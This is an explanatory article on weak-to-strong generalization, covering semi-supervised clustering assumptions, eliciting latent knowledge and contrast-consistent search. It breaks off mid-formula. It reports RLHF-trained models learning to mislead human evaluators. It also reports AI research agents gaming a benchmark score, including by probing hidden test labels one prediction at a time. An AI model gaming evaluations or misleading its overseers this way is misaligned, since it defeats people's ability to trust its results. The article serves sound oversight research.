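# When a model's internal groupings can correct its overseer's mistakes

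## Background: wrong labels, representations and the cluster assumption

Developers train most machine-learning models on inputs labeled by a person or another program, adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels. When the model is more capable than the labeler, some labels will be wrong, and training may copy those mistakes into the model. But a model that has already learned from a great deal of data represents similar cases close together internally, and if most labels within such a group are right, they can outweigh the few that are wrong. AI safety researchers who work on supervising models stronger than their supervisors study when to expect this. Much of the theory comes from semi-supervised learning, an older field that studies how unlabeled examples can make up for a shortage of labels.

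Suppose a mathematician reads proofs from a capable model and marks each one sound or unsound. The developers train the model on these marks so that it can grade proofs nobody has time to check. Some of the proofs cite the right theorems and reach a plausible conclusion but skip a step that nobody could fill in, and the mathematician, who is competent but hurried, marks them sound.

The mathematician here is the *overseer*, meaning the person, group or weaker model whose judgements supply the training labels. Each mark is a *weak label*, a label that may be wrong. A *trusted label* is one known to be correct, or far more reliable than the overseer's usual labels, such as a verdict that specialists reached after a month with the proof. The more capable model that trains on the weak labels is the *student*.

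Overseers do get fooled like this. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a batch of mathematical preprints from an internal OpenAI model, three of which the company withdrew within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About half of that batch was unverified at release, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, so the episode shows only that such errors occur. Liu also gives a closer match to the mathematician's case. An automated checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all of which the company's internal review had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. (Liu belongs to the group behind the checker.)

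In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people get fooled. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In one experiment, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. The model was trained on a simple stand-in for human approval, which rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% before this training to 45.7% after it, although the programs were hardly more often correct. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained model produced faulty programs that passed all of an evaluator's tests. The percentages are specific to small models from 2024, but the mistakes had a common cause, and that also applies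 to the mathematician.

### Representations and distance

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each, which every layer of the network then revises. The list at a given layer is the model's *representation* of the input at that layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. To get a single list for a whole proof, researchers often use the last token's, because only that list is computed from the entire text.

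Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The straight-line or Euclidean distance between points u and v works the same way in both:

d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)

The other common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two points from the origin and ignores their distances from it. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by both points' distances from the origin. The points (1, 1) and (3, 3) are about 2.8 apart in a straight line but have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, because they lie in the same direction. A *cluster* is a dense group of points separated from other groups by a sparse region.

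The clusters a researcher finds depend a good deal on the measure. Cosine similarity can mislead if all the points lie far from the origin on the same side, because every pair then looks alike. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) recommends subtracting the average point first. A worse problem is that a few coordinates can dominate the measure. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five coordinates out of 768 dominated both measures in the later layers of the language models tested. In one layer of the model XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average cosine similarity. The dominant coordinates were strongly correlated with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. Putting every coordinate on the same scale largely fixed the problem.

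Newer models vary in how evenly their variance is spread across directions. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions hold 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while models such as Llama-3-8B need hundreds to reach that share. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tried nineteen similarity measures on nineteen models that turn sentences into points. No measure beat cosine by a useful margin on the ten models whose variance was well spread. On the nine where a few directions dominated, a measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates had a correlation with reference judgements of similarity 0.053 higher than cosine's.

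Even with a well-chosen measure of distance, "near" can only mean nearer than most, because distances tend to bunch together in spaces with many dimensions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports that no two passages from a corpus of books lay within 15 units of each other in the model Pythia, and that only two of all the distances fell below 20. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also argue on theoretical grounds that ordinary Euclidean geometry does not fully capture how representations are organised, and they replace it with a geometry estimated from the representations themselves.

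If a plot of the mathematician's proofs fails to separate sound from unsound ones, or separates them neatly by typography, the cause may be a poor way of measuring distance. The student also doesn't have to rely on the measure the researcher chose. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates dominating cosine similarity did not dominate the models' own predictions. A claim that a model groups proofs by soundness is therefore incomplete without the layer, scaling and distance measure used.

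### The semi-supervised assumptions

In supervised learning, the learner receives inputs with their labels and finds a rule that maps inputs to labels. In unsupervised learning, it receives only inputs and looks for structure in them, such as clusters. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, place semi-supervised learning halfway between the two. The learner has some labelled examples and, usually, many more without labels.

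Unlabelled examples carry information only about p(x), the distribution of the inputs. They can improve predictions if p(x) is informative about p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, and several theorems give conditions under which it can be. Where it is not, unlabelled data may lower accuracy. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) treats this risk as inherent in semi-supervised learning. Every semi-supervised technique therefore relies on some assumption that links the distribution of the inputs to the labels.

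The *smoothness assumption* of ordinary supervised learning is that inputs close to each other should have similar outputs. No learner could generalise beyond its training examples without a similar assumption. The semi-supervised version applies to close points in densely populated regions. It implies that even two distant points should share an output if a chain of close neighbours connects them through a dense region. Points on opposite sides of a sparse gap can have different outputs.

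The *cluster assumption* is that points in the same cluster usually have the same true label. It follows from semi-supervised smoothness if we define a cluster as a set of points connected by chains through dense regions. A class can span several clusters. For example, sound proofs could fall into a dozen clusters and unsound ones into twenty, and the assumption would hold as long as few clusters mixed the two.

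*Low-density separation* is the assumption that the boundary between classes runs through sparse regions. Chapelle and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the cluster assumption, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two, and a boundary would have to cut through any cluster with many members of both classes. In their example of handwritten digits, a shape exactly on the boundary between 0 and 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. The two formulations still suggest different algorithms, one that starts by finding clusters and one that starts by pushing the boundary away from the data.

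Mey and Loog point out that the term *manifold assumption* has two meanings. The geometric version is that high-dimensional data lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. That alone implies nothing about labels. The stronger version adds that points close to each other *along* the surface have similar label probabilities. On a loosely coiled rope, for example, points on neighbouring coils may be a finger's width apart through the air but metres apart along the rope, and the stronger version uses the distance along the rope. This version is nearly the cluster assumption, with clusters measured along the surface.

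All of these assumptions except the purely geometric manifold assumption depend on how the points are labelled, so the same set of points can satisfy them for one labelling and violate them for another. If the student's representation groups proofs by subject, such as algebra or geometry, the cluster assumption holds very well for the label "algebra" but fails for "sound", because every group contains both sound and unsound proofs.

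### Few correct labels, or many doubtful ones

Classical semi-supervised learning uses a small set of labelled examples, assumed to be correct, and a much larger unlabelled set. Training minimises a sum of terms, including one that measures errors on the labelled examples and another that depends on the unlabelled points. The latter term might, for instance, penalise a boundary that runs through a dense region. The mathematician's marks pose a different problem, because every proof has a mark but some marks are wrong. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2021) calls the first situation incomplete supervision and the second inaccurate supervision.

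Semi-supervised methods partly carry over to labels that may be wrong. One of the earliest methods first finds the clusters and then uses the labelled points to assign a class to each. When the labels are doubtful, this amounts to a vote within each cluster, and whether the vote gives the right class depends on how the mistakes are distributed.

If labelling errors are independent of one another, a larger number of labels makes up for their lower quality. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) models this case by counting each weak label as a fraction of a correct one. Adding more weak labels then never hurts in the long run, because the errors cancel. Overseers' mistakes are seldom independent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a weak supervisor's errors as "instance-dependent", tied to features of the case, and as much harder to handle than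 uniform noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) also lists errors that vary with the source of the label and errors that an adversary selects. The errors of the students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues were close to the adversarial kind, because training had favoured the faulty programs that simple tests miss.

Repeating a check is a poor way to correct such errors. Liu reports a case in which twelve rounds of checking by leading AI systems found nothing wrong with a draft proof in number theory, and OSVerify then found an error. With an independent one-in-four chance of catching it in each round, all twelve rounds would have missed it only about 3% of the time. Either the checkers shared a blind spot or the chance per round was tiny, and in both cases more checks of the same kind would have helped little.

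The overseer makes *scattered errors* when the wrong labels are a minority within every cluster of the student's representation, and *concentrated errors* when they are the majority within some cluster. A hurried mathematician who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes scattered errors, and the majority label in each cluster is still correct. A mathematician who nearly always accepts a certain kind of polished but broken argument makes concentrated errors if the student's representation groups those arguments together. The majority label in that cluster is then wrong, and the student applies it even to arguments that the mathematician had marked correctly.

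An overseer's overall error rate does not show which kind of error it makes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines *ProofGrader*, an automated grader whose errors look balanced overall, with 10.8% of solutions scored more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. But such errors affected 28.9% of the solutions by o3, the model the grader runs on, and only 16.9% of those by the model it graded best. The grader also tended to give high marks to solutions that merely looked complete, and to treat fatal gaps as small omissions. Grouping the solutions by source would still leave these errors scattered, since 28.9% is a minority, but grouping them by "looks complete but rests on a broken step" might concentrate the errors. The student's representation determines which grouping matters, and an overseer cannot tell that from a list of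 topics.

### Measuring how much a student recovers

Burns and colleagues coined the term *weak-to-strong generalization* for a student becoming more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it trained on. In their experiments, a small language model stands in for the overseer. They first train it on correct labels, then use its predictions on fresh examples as weak labels to train a larger model. They also train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see what it can do with good supervision, and they call this result the strong ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that other researchers have adopted this procedure.

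The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that weak-label training closes:

PGR = (student on weak labels − supervisor) / (student on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on weak labels 72% and the student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12 / 20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. A student that scored 56% would have a PGR of −0.2. Students often surpass their supervisors, but *Trust Functions* (2026), looking back over this line of work, finds that they still do worse than students trained on correct labels.

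The measure has three limits. It needs trusted labels, both for the ceiling and for scoring, which an overseer lacks on the hardest cases. It is unstable when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves it by 0.5. It is also an average, so a student with a PGR of 0.6 may have recovered from every scattered error and inherited every concentrated one. That student would be unreliable on exactly the proofs that fool the mathematician.

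### Three expectations

One view is that a capable model already has the concept the overseer wants, so even fairly bad labels can be enough to identify it. A more pessimistic view is that the model learns whichever distinction is most *salient*, meaning most strongly represented, even if it is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A third, conditional view is that correction depends on how the errors are distributed among the clusters and on how wrongly and correctly labelled points neighbour each other (a property called expansion). This view fits the finding of *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) that the weak supervisor's quality limits the student.

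These views give different answers to six questions:

- When does the shape of unlabelled data carry any information about the labels?
- Do the distinctions that overseers care about, such as soundness, form separate groups inside language models?
- Which of the overseer's errors does the student inherit?
- When several distinctions fit the labels, which one wins?
- Does *self-training*, in which a model trains on labels that it produced or revised itself, correct mistakes or fix them in place?
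- How many trusted labels does it take to choose the right grouping?

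## The view that weak labels only need to point at a concept the model already has

The student may already have acquired a concept of soundness in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. If so, the mathematician's marks only need to indicate which of the student's many concepts the mathematician means, and marks that are right four times out of five may be enough for that. If the student instead had to learn what soundness is from the marks, every wrong mark would teach it something wrong.

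### Concepts first, labels second

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes this argument about human values. A model could in principle predict people's behaviour by simulating every molecule in their bodies. The simulation would contain all the information about human values, or about trees, but no simple part of it would correspond to either. But some neural networks trained for prediction have a single neuron, or a direction in the representation, that responds to trees.

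Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information about an object that is relevant to things far away from it and drops the rest, such as the positions of individual cells. A system with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict anything at a distance, so very different systems should arrive at the same ones. Wentworth thinks "human" is another natural abstraction, and that it includes human values roughly as "tree" includes branching patterns.

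Developers then train the model on feedback about what people want. This feedback is a poor proxy for human values, but a model that already has a simple representation of those values can score well by using it. In Wentworth's words, it uses "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

But the process that produced the feedback fits it even better than the intended concept does. "What this mathematician would mark as sound" fits all of the mathematician's marks, while "sound" fits only most of them. The feedback must therefore be good enough to single out the intended concept, yet noisy enough that the learner never works out how people produced it. Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Even if it is possible, more marks from the same mathematician could make matters worse by helping the student work out how the mathematician assigns them.

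Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction ends up with a simple representation of human values, but only a 10 to 20% chance that feedback selects that representation if it exists. Most of the doubt is therefore about the labels. The combined chance is 7 to 14%, which Wentworth rounds to about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth most expects failure through deception, which need not be intentional. Developers who try many training objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well are selecting for systems that look right. Soundness is better defined than human values, so these odds do not carry over to the mathematician's proofs, but the problem of the window still applies to them.

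Collin Burns, later the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, argued in 2022 that there are few rival concepts to choose between. Tracking whether the text so far is true helps a model predict what comes next, because true statements tend to be followed by more true statements. The model may also track what a person would say, but tracking what one particular celebrity would believe about every sentence would be much less useful. Burns guessed that one to three bits would be enough to pick the right concept, and pointed out that even 1,024 concepts would need only ten.

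Truth also has a structure that most features lack, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns and co-authors had used this in a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a direction in the representation that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation, without using any labels. (Such a search can settle on a conspicuous feature other than truth, a weakness that Anthropic has since tested directly.)

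Counting bits understates the difficulty of the task when the bits come from the overseer. The mathematician's marks can rule out a candidate such as "neatly typeset", but no number of them can rule out "what the mathematician would accept". For that case, Burns proposed using questions too hard for any human, on which a feature that tracks human opinion should hover around 50/50, while one that tracks the model's own belief should be confident. This test works if people's errors come from ignorance they are aware of. It would not help with a polished but broken proof, because the mathematician accepts it confidently, and a feature that tracked the mathematician's verdicts would be confident too.

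Burns estimated a roughly 75 to 80% chance that a superhuman language model would represent truth as simply as current models represent similar features, or that developers could easily modify it to do so. Burns assigned most of that probability to the second possibility.

### GPT-2 supervising GPT-4

Burns and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They hoped that "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows". These models are now far behind the best ones, but most work on the question still starts from these experiments.

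They used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer. The second was chess puzzles, in which the models had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling, in which the models had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred.

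Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but the share of the gap they recovered varied a great deal:

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a wider gap between the models | What raised the PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rose as the student grew | An added confidence term |
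| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | Fell as the student grew | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Further training on the conversations without their ratings |

The pointing view predicts the language results. Larger students presumably have better concepts, and the same weak labels elicited more from them. The chess results fit the view poorly, because a larger model knows more chess yet recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some large students trained on labels from very weak supervisors even chose worse moves than they did without that training, so training on the labels had hidden knowledge they already had.

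Reward modelling offers the most direct evidence that the student's existing concepts matter. Burns and colleagues suspected that pretrained models do not represent the comparison between two responses very prominently, so they trained the students to predict the text of both good and bad conversations, without the human ratings. PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the model that set the ceiling the same extra training. The weak labels were no better than before, so the improvement must have come from the student.

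#### Letting the student disagree

In the most successful experiment on language tasks, the researchers rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted the supervisor:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's predicted probability moves away from the target. The weight α started at 0 and rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose the mathematician marks a proof unsound (0) and the student leans towards sound (1). When α is 0, the target is the mathematician's mark. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, which still favours sound.

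For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt small students and had little effect when the gap between the models was small. That makes sense, because a student's own answers deserve this much weight only if they are better than the labels. Burns and colleagues also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes". This was reasonable only because they had already balanced the answers. An overseer who does not know what share of the proofs are sound would have to estimate it.

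#### Signs of imitation

Something like Wentworth's worry about the far edge of the window appeared in these experiments. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, well before the student had seen all the data once, because it was learning the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 0.15 over training to the end. But finding that moment required correct labels, which an overseer would not have. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked gave only part of the benefit.

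Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, another sign that they copied mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes, even without early stopping. Burns and colleagues were cautious about this result because GPT-4 had never trained to predict the mistakes of small language models. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may predict human mistakes very well.

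To test this, they made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This is the paper's most damaging result for the pointing view, because the student knew as much about the tasks as before and the only change was that a rival concept had become easier to use. Including the answer to copy in the input is an extreme case, but it shows that having the right concept is not enough if the overseer's verdict is easier to predict.

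How much the student improved on its supervisor also depended on the kind of errors in the labels. In a simpler setting, the team trained only a linear classifier on a model's representation of science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student barely improved on it. When the team instead took correct labels and flipped them at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did substantially better than its labels.

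#### What the labels left in the representation

Burns and colleagues also tested what a student represents separately from what it answers. They used correct labels to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads an answer off a model's representation. The probe averaged 72% accuracy on the original pretrained model and 78% on a model first trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so the weak labels closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. This suggests that weak labels can bring out a concept in the representation while the model's output still follows some of the overseer's mistakes, although the probe needed correct labels to read that concept.

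Prompting gave similar results. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after full training on correct labels. Five examples can hardly teach a task, so the models must already have had most of the ability they needed. Five weakly labelled examples worked less well than five correct ones.

Versions of these tasks probably appeared in the pretraining text, for example on question-and-answer forums, and knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The weak labels came from AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A linear classifier trained on these labels, using one of the stronger models, reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct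 labels, for a PGR of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore point at a category that a model has never seen named, at least for everyday objects.

### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the overseer's labels altogether. If the model already has the concept, a set of labels that follows it should hang together, so that the model can predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for such a set. It scores a set of labels D as follows:

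U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, given the other examples and their labels. Suppose there are four proofs. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the natural logarithms sum to about −0.42. If it gives each label only 0.6, they sum to about −2.04, so the first set of labels scores higher. Marking every proof "sound" would also make the labels very predictable, so the score subtracts contradictions, such as marking two proofs "sound" when they reach different final answers to the same problem.

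Checking every possible set of labels is impossible, since a thousand examples allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The search starts by labelling a few examples, typically eight, at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labelled examples, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps a change that raises the score. It may also keep one that lowers the score, but this is less likely when the drop is large, and becomes less likely as the search continues. The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

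They then trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples:

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on crowdsourced human labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
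| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | – |

The last task is the closest to supervising a more capable model. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on it, yet training on ICM's labels came within a point of training on correct labels. In a control experiment, labels with the same share of errors as ICM's, but with the errors placed at random, gave substantially worse results, so the models don't simply tolerate wrong labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better match the model's own understanding of the task.

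They also built a task on which the method was bound to fail. They paired poems so that exactly one in each pair contained the word "sun", made that poem the preferred one, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They describe the preference as not salient to the model. A language model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but it had no reason to choose that distinction over ordinary ideas of poetic quality, and even a few labels would have supplied one.

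The prompts in the successful tasks did point to the concept in words, by asking whether a claim was true or which response was more helpful and harmless. ICM therefore replaces the overseer's labels with the overseer's description of the task. That might be an improvement for the mathematician, because the question "is this proof sound?" contains no wrong marks. But it depends on the model connecting the word "sound" with real soundness rather than with what mathematicians usually accept.

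Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The judge was another Anthropic reward model, so these scores are less independent than the benchmark results.

The benefit of good labels is clearer in the reward models behind such assistants. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons beat training on 512 human-labelled ones by 6%, but training on 5,000 human-labelled comparisons beat ICM on average. On two hard test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. On those sets, the human labels seem to have done more than point at a concept that ICM could already find.

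### Claude agents on the weak-to-strong problem

The highest PGR so far in this line of work comes from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using a weak one's supervision. Both were Qwen models. The supervisor had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the student had four billion. The task was to predict which chat responses people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

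The study describes five of the agents' methods in detail, and two of them use the structure of the student's representation. The better of these two scored 0.93. It starts with a CCS probe, which finds a direction in the representation without labels but cannot tell which end means "better". The weak labels point to the right end by majority, which takes about one bit of information. The method then gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak label agree. After a first round of training on these examples, it adjusts the student further so that its answers are confident and reverse when the two responses swap places. Finally, it combines sixteen separately trained students. The weak labels also served as training targets in the first round, so they supplied much more than one bit overall.

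The other method, Overlap Density, scored 0.75 and comes close to applying the cluster assumption directly. It rates each example by whether its nearest neighbours in the student's representation have the same weak label, how densely populated the region is, and how well a simple classifier can predict the weak label from the example's position. It also gives higher ratings to examples on which the supervisor was moderately uncertain. The student then trains only on the higher-rated half. This should remove scattered errors, because a wrong label among correct ones disagrees with its neighbours. But it would easily let through concentrated errors, because most of their neighbours have the same wrong label.

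The other three methods worked from the models' predictions or from the course of training. One of these, EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the supervisor errs in different circumstances and uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's prediction. Suppose the student gives a proof an 80% chance of being sound, and the mathematician, who is right 60% of the time on such proofs, marks it unsound. The chance that it is sound becomes (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, so the combined label is still "sound".

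The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the hidden test labels. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified these entries. The agents could still submit as many legitimate attempts as they liked, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from selecting attempts that happened to suit that test set.

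Results on other data are therefore more informative. The researchers tested the agents' two best ideas on such data, allowing changes only to their settings. The best idea achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on coding. This second idea relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker for code. This is what the pointing view would predict, since a method that draws on the student's existing knowledge should fail where the student knows little.

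The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the gain of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as EM Posterior, so the trial did not test the methods that use the student's representation. (On a different problem, reducing known failures such as deception, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents' methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.)

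Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the pretrained model's own preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct many labels. They elicited these preferences in the simplest way, as a single letter, A or B, with no reasoning beforehand. They suspect that this method did not bring out all of the model's knowledge, but they did not try letting it reason first.

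## The view that training picks up whatever stands out most

Even if a capable model has a good concept of soundness, training on the mathematician's marks may select a different concept. A model that learns to predict mathematical writing also learns about mathematicians, including which arguments they tend to accept. Sceptics of the pointing view expect training to settle on whichever concept fits the marks and is most salient in the representation. They see no general reason why that should be the concept the overseer wanted.

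### Reporting the truth or predicting the overseer

The best-known version of the argument is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage looks just as reassuring as it does for plans that keep the diamond safe. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The developers therefore attach a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on the answers of people who have watched the footage.

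Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the internal variables that represent the diamond's location and puts them into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. The two give the same answers and have the same loss wherever people are right, but the human simulator has the lower loss where people make mistakes, because it reproduces them.

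Suppose the mathematician marks 1,000 proofs and gets 100 wrong. A student that reports soundness matches 900 of the marks, and a student that predicts the mathematician matches all 1,000. If the developers could find and discard the 100 wrong marks, both students would match the remaining 900, so those marks wouldn't distinguish between them. To favour the student that reports soundness, the developers need trusted labels on proofs that the mathematician would misjudge.

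Even those may not be enough in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label what really happened. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of. The equivalent student would have learned which proofs specialists accept after a month of study. That student would be a very good grader for many purposes, since it would fail only on errors that the specialists would also miss.

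Developers could also penalise complexity. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping may grow as the predictor's model of the world becomes more detailed and less like ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Simulating a person could eventually be simpler than translating.

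Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, most of which the human simulator doesn't need. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful.

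These arguments prove less than they may seem to, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They say only that it is not obvious which reporter their basic method would find. However, they also mostly assume that the human answers used as labels contain no mistakes, and real labels are likely to be less accurate.

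### Opinions as groups in the representation

A language model may already have learned most of what it needs to answer a question by simulating a person. People's opinions shape almost everything they write, so representing those opinions helps a model predict their writing.

A reader commenting on Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* made a similar point. A very good predictor would have a concept of what people *say* about values as well as any concept of values themselves, and probably several such concepts for different groups of people. Feedback based on what people say would match these concepts better than a concept of values, and the more of them there are, the more likely one of them is to match best. Wentworth basically agreed, and for this reason expected alignment by default to fail even if models do represent human values simply. The estimate of 10 to 20% was roughly based on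 this. Another reader suggested finding and temporarily removing the concepts of what people say before training on the feedback, but did not think it was likely to work.

If "the mathematician would accept this" stands out in the student's representation, polished but broken proofs are grouped with the sound ones, and clumsy but sound proofs may be grouped with the broken ones. The groups can be dense and well separated. Each of the mathematician's marks agrees with the marks around it, so a vote within each group repeats the mathematician's mistakes.

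A more capable model may find this grouping more easily. A weak model may be unable to distinguish the mathematician's mistakes from noise. A model that is better at modelling mathematicians can detect what the mistakes have in common, and may represent them as part of a single, predictable pattern of judgement.

### Contrast-consistent search

A method without human labels has no overseer to imitate, so it might seem to avoid the problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed CCS, which searches without labels for a direction in the model's activations that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

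The researchers first turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, exactly one of which is correct, such as "Is this proof sound? Yes" and "Is this proof sound? No." They then run the model on both statements and record its representation of each.

The most obvious difference between the two representations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers *normalize* the representations by subtracting the average "Yes" representation from every "Yes" representation, and doing the same for "No". Suppose one coordinate averages 10 for "Yes" and 2 for "No". A pair with values 11 and 1 becomes 1 and −1, while a pair with values 9 and 3 becomes −1 and 1. The average gap of 8 between the two endings disappears, but the two pairs still differ, perhaps because one proof is sound and the other is not.

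A linear probe then turns each normalized representation into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

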